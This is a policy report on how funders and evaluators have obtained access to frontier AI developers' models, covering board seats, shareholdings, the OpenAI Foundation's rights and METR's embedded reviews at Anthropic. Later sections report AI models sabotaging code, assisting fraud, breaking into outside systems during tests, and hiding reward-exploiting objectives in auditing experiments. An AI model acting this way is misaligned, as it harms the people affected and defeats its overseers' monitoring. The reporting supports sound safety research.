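Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed to review models jointly for safety. In a document for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the companies had set up in 2021. The board would review any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold before the model was first released or used in a later product, and the review would include a search for the model's capabilities. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through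 this process.

On paper, this let Microsoft see a model's dangerous abilities before the public could use it, which safety researchers often want to do. But in its account of the process, Microsoft does not explain whether the board could stop a release or what would happen if one company ignored the board.

The New Yorker reported that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. The reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

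Earlier reporting supports part of this account. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's chatbot months before it told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. The report makes the test more believable, but it is not evidence that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 or that Microsoft had skipped the safety board.

The Wall Street Journal later described a similar disagreement about Bing's public launch. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, anonymous sources said OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into the search engine, but Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

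If these accounts are accurate, the board could review a model but could not stop a partner from using it once the partner had a working copy and a product to put it in. A safety funder might ask for a seat on a similar board, which could bring early test results but would give the funder a say over releases only if the contracts made the board's approval a condition of using the model. Even then, the funder would depend on the companies to tell the board about a test like the one in India.

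### Research on GPT-4 before and after its release

The best-known research from Microsoft's privileged access is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. While OpenAI was still developing GPT-4, they gave an early version new problems in mathematics, programming, law and other fields, asked it to draw a unicorn in code, and judged its answers. They argued that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence.

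The researchers had early access to GPT-4, but their experiments were black-box and did not examine its activations. They also lacked full details of the training data and had to assume it might include any published test, which is partly why they invented their own. OpenAI trained the model further for safety before releasing it, so outsiders who tried the same prompts on the public version could get different answers.

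METR had no stake in OpenAI like Microsoft's, but its later access to GPT-5.6 Sol was at least as useful for the kind of testing Bubeck's team did.

Other researchers at Microsoft had less access than Bubeck's team. The Journal reported in 2023 that a few teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights, while most employees had to treat the models like any outside supplier's product. Some of Microsoft's researchers complained. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but the arrangement is consistent with how careful developers restrict their own staff's access.

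The testimony and press reports about Microsoft's licence describe engineers using OpenAI's technology to run models, build products and learn how to train their own. None mentions Microsoft staff using the weights for interpretability or alignment research. This is only weak evidence that no one did, because the lawyers and reporters were interested in money and control, and Microsoft might keep such work private. Even less is public about what Amazon's and Google's researchers have done with Claude.

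A licence can therefore give a company access to a model's weights while most of its researchers still have only ordinary access. A foundation that bought similar rights through a company or university would need the contract to name its researchers as users and to reserve time on the model for them, so that product teams who want the same machines can't take it.

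## What earlier investors and donors concerned with safety obtained

Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in AI developers to get products and cloud customers. A few donors and investors have backed the same companies partly because they worried about AI safety. They obtained board seats and large shareholdings, and the charity that controls OpenAI obtained a written right of access to the company's research and staff. None is known to have used such rights to study a model's internals.

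### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as the adviser to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

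OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and less from how OpenAI used the money. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, form relationships with leading researchers, and understand the field well enough to react if AI advanced faster than expected. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings, and to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), for study of future policy problems, and for good basic research.

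The published terms do not mention access to models or code. A funder had less reason to ask for it in 2017, because OpenAI had no products and published much of its research. Someone who attended its meetings every week would also have heard much that outsiders did not. But this information came through one person's visits, and new management could have stopped inviting him to anything except board meetings.

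Critics thought the seat was a poor purchase. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI did not need the money and was really getting the approval of a respected safety funder. The money probably mattered more than he thought, because OpenAI has since put its total charitable donations at roughly $130 million, which would make this grant nearly a quarter of them.

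Hoffman may still have been right that OpenAI was not selling a board seat to the highest bidder. According to an account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online forum discussion, Sam Altman treated the seat more as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline. The two organisations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A funder without these ties might have offered $30 million and not received a seat.

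It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved. An anonymous commenter in the same discussion wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one director's influence is difficult to demonstrate. During the three years of the grant, OpenAI created its for-profit arm and signed its first licence with Microsoft. Karnofsky's position on those decisions is not public.

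Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left the company and helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director that year. She and other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky had later joined Anthropic to help with its safety strategy. As an employee, he could probably learn more about Anthropic's models than he had learned about OpenAI's as a director.

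Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading developer, and how far the two agreed about risk. OpenAI clearly remained a leading developer. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the detailed review it planned for the end of the three years, so whether it thought the partnership had changed either organization is unknown. Karnofsky later defended the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, while acknowledging that some people think OpenAI has done harm by speeding up AI.

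### DeepMind's investors and its sale to Google

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind, the London company that is now Google's main AI laboratory, and served as a director. He has long worried that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he co-founded two organisations that work on such risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He has said he invested in AI companies to keep up with their work and argue for safety from the inside.

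Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. It became the only shareholder, which ended whatever influence Tallinn had as an investor. A safety funder could lose its position in the same way, because an acquirer usually buys out minority investors, and a research right that depends on holding shares ends when those shares are sold.

DeepMind's founders stayed with the company and tried to protect its safety work in the terms of its sale to Google. According to press reports from the time, they wanted a ban on military uses and an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. The Economist later reported that a separate agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

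DeepMind's founders were in an unusually strong bargaining position, one that few foundations will ever match. Google wanted them and their researchers as much as the technology, and Facebook had reportedly also been interested in buying the company.

The results were still disappointing. Google never named the members of the ethics board, and outsiders could not tell whether it was doing anything. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. In February 2025, Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons. The 2014 terms may have had more effect inside Google than the public could see, but there is no sign that the founders could enforce them once Google owned DeepMind.

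The ethics board shows why vague promises are risky for a funder. A research agreement needs to state what happens if the developer fails to provide the agreed access.

### Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX as investors in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. The founders' focus on safety probably attracted both men. It is unclear how much each invested, or whether either negotiated any right to study the company's models.

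In 2023 Tallinn welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but acknowledged that backing it had added another company to the race. That March he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. After the crisis at OpenAI in November, he warned against relying on voluntary governance arrangements to keep AI companies safe. He would have had less reason to take these public positions if he had thought his shares gave him a good way to steer Anthropic.

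Moskovitz's stake is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, estimates that he put $20 million to $50 million into Anthropic's first two rounds and held between 0.8 and 2.5 percent of the company in January 2026. It also says that he moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. These figures deserve little weight until a better source confirms them. If they are roughly right, the investment has made a great deal of money for charity, regardless of its effect on safety.

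People around Moskovitz also had a seat on Anthropic's board. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, held it until 2024. It is not public whether Muehlhauser got the seat through Moskovitz's investment or through his own standing with the founders, who knew Open Philanthropy well.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought far more of Anthropic than either of them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to efforts to reduce risks from AI. In April 2022, Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round that he had led. FTX provided about $500 million. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article on Augment, a site for investors in private companies, dates the investment to 2021 and puts the stake at roughly 8 percent.

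FTX invested half a billion dollars in Anthropic but received non-voting shares and no board seat, although Bankman-Fried claimed to care about the company's mission. Dario Amodei has since said that he set these limits because he saw enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried. His caution turned out to be justified. The episode will not make developers less wary of other rich donors who want special access.

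FTX collapsed in November 2022, before it had done anything publicly known with the stake. Bankman-Fried had used customers' money for investments, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX's estate sold the Anthropic shares to repay creditors. It sold about two-thirds of the stake in March 2024 and the rest later that year for roughly $450 million. Augment gives a total of $884 million, but that seems to be the price of the March sale alone. At the offer price in November 2026, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion.

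The buyers of FTX's stake in Anthropic were mostly institutional investors with no particular interest in safety. If FTX had also held a research right, its lawyers might have tried to sell it too, or Anthropic might have ended it. A funder can guard against this by putting the right in a contract with the research institution that will use it, so that the funder's insolvency does not end the project.

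FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, promised large grants to AI safety groups and others, but the bankruptcy estate clawed some of the money back, which did lasting damage to funders' confidence. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that organisations, including Coefficient Giving, that expect donations from Anthropic's staff still have FTX in mind. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer he thought that donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face the same clawbacks, even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

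### Charities that hold or expect Anthropic shares

A charity can own shares in a developer without being able to vote them. Rijo reports that two charitable shareholders in Anthropic have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares and which they cannot simply cancel. Anthropic filed both proxies among its material contracts in October 2026, and the exhibits should name the charities and give the terms. A funder that hopes to receive Anthropic shares as a gift should read the exhibits first, because Anthropic might ask it for a similar proxy.

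Anthropic probably wanted the proxies partly to keep donated shares from weakening the founders' control. The charities may have been happy to give up votes they had no plans to use, since they could still sell the shares and spend the proceeds. Charity law may also have contributed.

The founders' special share normally outweighs the charities' votes, so those votes could matter only if the founders deadlocked. In a deadlock, Amodei would have extra votes if the charities' shares are voting shares.

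More charities will probably hold Anthropic shares soon. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out how much the company and its staff have promised:

- The shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth about $74 billion on November 23. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises by half.
- About half of the staff take part in a donation programme. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion of shares, and Anthropic's matching gifts could add about $53 billion.
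- The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but can change their minds.

A small part of this could pay for a great deal of safety research, but it would not bring access to Claude. The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic, which decides what to do with the shares. Staff can often choose which charities benefit, but a charity that receives shares from an employee gets no contract with Anthropic. Most of the staff's shares cannot be sold or given away until spring 2027. Donations can also sit for years in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no minimum yearly payout.

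Recipients may also find it harder to criticise Anthropic when part of their income depends on its share price. That would be a serious problem for a group that wanted to publish unwelcome findings about Claude, and the shares would give it no compensating benefit.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and control

The OpenAI Foundation is the closest existing case of a charity with a large stake in a developer and a formal role in its safety decisions. It is the renamed nonprofit that started OpenAI in 2015. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about a quarter of the new public benefit corporation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its stake was nearly as large as Microsoft's, though later funding rounds have probably reduced both. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that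 the Foundation planned to spend $25 billion on health and AI safety.

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, before it could restructure. They agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The fullest public versions of these commitments are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with numbered terms.

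The Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N shares, which give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic also has shares called Class N, but those have no ordinary votes. The Foundation can also remove OpenAI's directors, and its approval is needed to sell the company, change the company's mission, or create new shares that can vote on directors. It keeps these powers for as long as it holds the shares, and must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole power of appointment.

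On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, called the final arrangement a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*, 2025). In a September 2026 follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) again singled out the directors' duty on safety and security as the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states had secured.

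### The safety committee and its information

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The California agreement requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety decisions. No Anthropic shareholder is known to have comparable powers.

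The agreement mentions halting a release but is less clear on whether the committee could stop OpenAI from using a model internally. The committee could probably object, since its general authority covers development as well as deployment. But a developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before planning any release, so a specific power over internal use would be safer.

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and any additional information they get about safety and security.

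This is a much stronger right than the financial reports large investors usually get, but it depends on what the directors are told. If engineers find a strange behaviour and management does not report it to the board, this term gives Kolter no separate right to the test results.

Some critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a possible counterexample, although staff and Microsoft helped to reverse it within days. If anything, that episode supports a milder version of Weissman's criticism, which is that the nonprofit had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make the decision last.

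### The Foundation's right to research, models and staff

The commitments also give the Foundation a right to OpenAI's technology. Delaware's brief list includes Foundation access to the company's "advanced research, intellectual property, products and platforms", such as AI models and APIs, and to its employees. The stated purpose is to advance the mission.

California's version, in paragraph 13, requires the company to provide the access without charge if the Foundation reasonably needs it to support its mission. If the two cannot agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent, and the paragraph gives no end date. But any access to advanced research and intellectual property must be set up in a way that preserves the value of that property.

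On paper, the Foundation's access compares well with what Microsoft obtained that same week. It has no end date, unlike Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft has no known power to settle a disagreement in its own favour. But Microsoft can use the technology to build and sell products, while the Foundation's access has to serve its mission.

The paragraph does not mention model weights, activations, unreleased models or training data. "Intellectual property" is probably broad enough to cover the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft listed weights among Microsoft's IP rights in their October 2025 announcement, so OpenAI would find it awkward to argue otherwise. "Advanced research" should cover at least some unreleased work. But "models" appears in a list of products and platforms, so OpenAI could offer free API access and say that it had provided the models.

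OpenAI might also use the limit about preserving value to refuse to hand over a copy of the weights, while letting the Foundation's researchers run experiments on OpenAI's servers. That would be acceptable for most safety research. It would be much worse if OpenAI used the limit to stop researchers from publishing a fault in a model, on the ground that bad news lowers the value of its property. The paragraph does not address publication.

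Another gap is that the right of access belongs to the Foundation, and paragraph 13 does not mention outside researchers or groups that the Foundation funds. The Foundation could hire safety researchers, whose work would fit its mission of making AI benefit humanity. It could also try to bring in outsiders under confidentiality agreements, but if the company objected, the Foundation's board would have to be willing to overrule it.

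That willingness is uncertain because the two boards overlap. The commitments required only two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. If the company refused access, most of the people settling the dispute could therefore be its own directors. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, which is a weak safeguard.

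The practical details belong in a Support and Services Agreement between the Foundation and the company, which the California document describes as still to come. That agreement would show whether the Foundation can send researchers to work with the models or mainly gets free software and office help. Paragraph 13 could support either, because it covers advanced research as well as "operational and programmatic support", which a charity with $25 billion to give away could use in many ordinary ways.

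Outsiders cannot enforce any of this. California's agreement applies only to the state and OpenAI, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The state can ask questions at meetings with the Foundation twice a year and with the company's senior staff every quarter. A researcher whom OpenAI turned away would have to persuade the Foundation or the attorney general to act.

The Foundation had controlled OpenAI from the start and did not buy its position. The company also could not restructure without dealing with two attorneys general whose job is to protect charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general lists fair access to OpenAI's technology among the main concerns of her review.

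A safety funder might do better to work with the Foundation than to imitate it. It could offer to pay for a small team of researchers inside the Foundation, who would ask for access under paragraph 13. This would cost a tiny fraction of the price of a large stake, and would test whether the right to research and models provides access in practice. The weakness is that the researchers would work for the charity that controls OpenAI, so they would need a firm promise that they could publish.

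### Comparing the cases

The table lists what each holder is known to have obtained. "None known" means no public evidence of a right has turned up, though a private contract might contain one.

| Holder | Money or stake | Governance right | Information | Technical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy at OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million grant, no shares | One director | Board papers and weekly visits | None known |
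| Tallinn at DeepMind, until 2014 | Early investment, size unclear | Director | Board papers | None known |
| DeepMind's founders at Google, 2014 | Sold the company | Ethics board, with little visible effect | Unclear | Had it already, as managers |
| Tallinn at Anthropic, from 2021 | Led a $124 million round | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Moskovitz at Anthropic, from 2021 | Perhaps 1 or 2 percent | Unclear; an Open Philanthropy employee was a director until 2024 | Unclear | None known |
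| FTX at Anthropic, 2022 to 2024 | About $500 million for roughly 8 percent | None | Unclear | None known |
| Two charities at Anthropic, 2026 | Unclear | Gave their votes to the chief executive | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI Foundation, from 2025 | About a quarter of the company | Appoints the board; can halt releases | Everything directors receive, through Kolter | Written right to research, IP, models and staff; use unclear |

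Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board with a $30 million grant, while FTX invested more than sixteen times as much in Anthropic and got no vote. Timing and trust explain this difference better than the amounts of money do. OpenAI was small in 2017 and its staff knew Karnofsky well, whereas Amodei distrusted Bankman-Fried.

The table cannot be used to estimate how often a funder would succeed. These cases are known because the companies became famous or the investor ended up in court. If a developer had refused a donor's request for access in 2018, or granted it under a confidentiality agreement, there would be no public record. The eight rows are also not independent, because they involve three developers and a small circle of people, several of whom were friends, housemates or relatives.

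It is also unclear whether any of the private investors ever asked for research access. Most seem to have wanted influence over a company's direction, and a board seat was a reasonable request for that purpose. Their lack of technical access is therefore poor evidence that developers would refuse a funder who asked for it directly and offered to pay for it. It is better evidence that shares and board seats do not bring access unless a contract grants it.

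The OpenAI Foundation's example proves that a developer can sign a document giving a charity access to its research, models and staff without wrecking its business or scaring off investors. OpenAI raised far more money after it made that promise than before. A funder negotiating with a developer could use paragraph 13 as a starting draft and add what it leaves out: the weights or a good interface to them, access before release, named outside researchers, and the right to publish.

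## Deep access obtained without owning shares

METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, owns no part of Anthropic, but in October 2026 it got deeper access to the company than any of the safety-minded investors in the last section appears to have had. Researchers at a British government institute and on developers' own programmes have also worked with models without anyone buying shares for them. Two large companies have paid cash for licences to a smaller developer's technology.

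### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more access gradually. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of its report, a draft internal review, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. In early 2026, it gave METR a version of the next sabotage report that included five passages missing from the public one (METR 2026).

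METR used this position to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view partly on tests it had run.

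The October 20 review covered misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

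Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made only small changes after the company commented. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement of the withheld examples.

After the three reviewers had started work, Anthropic offered METR much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In the first section's terms, this is mostly "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and staff. It is unclear whether the six can also run experiments on a model's activations.

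Under the new arrangement, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in categories of sensitive information it set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

METR published its first results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also described Anthropic's power to redact as covering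 any non-public information, which sounds broader than the fixed categories in the October announcement.

Even so, the public found out something it could not have learned from Anthropic's own report. In August the company had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

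In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because a verdict alone gives other scientists nothing to check. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, added that companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly investigators if investigators publish only their verdicts. The November assessment fell well short of her standard. Its subject was probably the worst possible one for openness, since competitors want evidence about how a developer speeds up its research. A safety funder's researchers would meet less resistance on topics such as deception or faulty monitoring, where Anthropic cut nothing from the October review.

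Sharing records with an outsider can also reveal problems that the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

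METR has also had deep access at OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI gave one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, three weeks to study how it monitors its own AI agents.

Donors pay for most of this. METR's policy has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. At the offer price, that would have bought about 0.005 percent of Anthropic. Funding a group like METR is probably the cheapest way for a funder to get researchers this close to a frontier developer, but METR had spent years earning developers' trust, and a new group could not expect the same access.

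A group with this access also becomes a target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A funder would have to budget for protection against such attacks before any developer shared much with its researchers.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it reviews, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

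The charge that METR is close to Anthropic is fair, but METR has repeatedly published material unwelcome to Anthropic, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Gyges's argument about revocation is stronger. Dario Amodei called the access a unilateral commitment when he announced it in September, and no public contract obliges Anthropic to continue it. Ending it would embarrass the company, which gives METR some protection while people are paying attention.

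### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 frontier models, some of them before release. Taxpayers fund it, and its access to American companies' models depends on voluntary agreements.

Those agreements were weak at first. Leading developers promised at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models, but Politico reported the following April that most had yet to let the institute test one before release. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had published joint pre-release tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

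The institute's access has since deepened. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving it models with fewer safeguards, internal documents about OpenAI's defences, and the chain of thought of its misuse-monitoring system. The institute used these to look for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological weapons. That December, Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the institute that promised shared access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. These public accounts mostly describe testing a model from outside with unusual help from the developer, and do not describe the institute's staff holding the weights of a closed model.

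The institute's agreements with developers are mostly private, so it is unclear who can stop it from publishing. It does publish unwelcome news. For example, Anthropic mentions that the institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which reflected badly on both the model and the test.

A foundation cannot offer what attracts developers to the institute, such as links to the intelligence services and a government's good opinion. It can help pay for related work. The institute's Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that began in 2025 with £15 million, has taken money from philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic. Researchers who receive grants from the fund do not get the institute's access to models with them.

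### Programmes for outside researchers

Most outside researchers get much less access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered free API credits to researchers who apply, and OpenAI's standard offer has been up to $1,000. That is enough for a small project by a doctoral student who could not otherwise afford the queries. Recipients still have only a customer's level of access, and the developer can change its criteria or close the programme at any time. However, they can generally publish without approval, as long as they follow the ordinary terms of use.

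Fellowships bring researchers closer to a developer's staff. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people from outside the company to spend several months on a safety project with an Anthropic mentor. Recent terms included a stipend of about $3,850 a week and a generous compute budget. But Anthropic has told applicants to expect to work mainly with open-weight models and public APIs, so fellows usually can't examine the internals of closed models directly, though they get advice from people who know those models well.

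*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such a programme can produce. Lynch did the work as an Anthropic fellow, with co-authors from Anthropic, the UK institute and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The paper describes frontier models from several companies sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as agents in invented situations. Such experiments need many queries and good scenarios, but not the weights. Researchers can use them to establish that a model misbehaves, but they learn much less about why.

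A safety funder could finance many more such projects without negotiating with anyone. It would need a special agreement only for questions that black-box methods cannot answer, so the value of an agreement depends on how many of those questions there are.

### Research on the value of a model's internals

The most direct test comes from Anthropic. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train it, and to hide this. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model as an API customer would, did not find it.

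This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but with only one team in the black-box group, bad luck or weaker investigators could explain its failure. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data was one of the most useful things they did. A funder that obtained only the weights might not do as well.

*AuditBench* (2026), a later and larger experiment, points the other way. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and used only the models' answers. This was partly because the agent often failed to make good use of evidence from its tools, so skilled people might learn more from the internals than it did.

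Evidence from a model's internals can also mislead. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain words. Developers usually build it from a copy of the model it will inspect. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave one open model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other. The same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word.

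If the result holds for frontier models, researchers who receive only the finished model may build their instruments from a model they distrust. They would also want either an earlier version, from before the developer introduced the suspect behaviour, or another model they have reason to trust. An access agreement could easily include this, though it would also be easy to overlook.

In all three studies, researchers planted the behaviours themselves, usually with a little extra training. Faults that arise during the main training of a frontier model might be easier or harder to find. For now, the research supports paying for access to internals to find out what caused a behaviour or whether a model is concealing something, but it does not show that the weights are valuable for every safety question.

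### The Inflection and Character.AI licences

A funder that wants more than access by invitation might try to buy a licence outright. Two deals from 2024 are sometimes treated as price benchmarks for such a licence.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, the chatbot start-up he had co-founded. Microsoft already owned shares in Inflection, but it paid separately for this deal. Press reports put the payment at about $650 million, of which $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. The licence, whose full terms are private, let Microsoft use Inflection's models and offer them to customers on Azure.

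Google made a similar deal that August with Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. It took a non-exclusive licence to the company's existing language model technology and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of its roughly 130 staff. Both founders had worked at Google before, and Shazeer had co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the price was $2.7 billion and that many people at Google saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for paying it.

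On paper, nearly all of the money was a licence fee for technology. The fee gave the start-up cash to compensate its investors, as it had to do after losing its founders. For Microsoft, the arrangement may have made the deal look less like a takeover to competition authorities. Britain's CMA still treated the hiring and the licence together as a merger, which it cleared in September 2024.

Microsoft had little need for Inflection's models, since it already held a licence to OpenAI's stronger ones. If Google's licence was worth nothing to it, Google paid about $90 million for each person it hired, which is high but within the range that press reports gave for star AI researchers in 2025. But the staff may have been valuable largely because they knew how to improve the technology that came with them. The two totals therefore give only a rough ceiling on what each buyer thought the technology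 was worth. The same is true of the total for Google's later deal with Windsurf, which also combined a licence with hiring.

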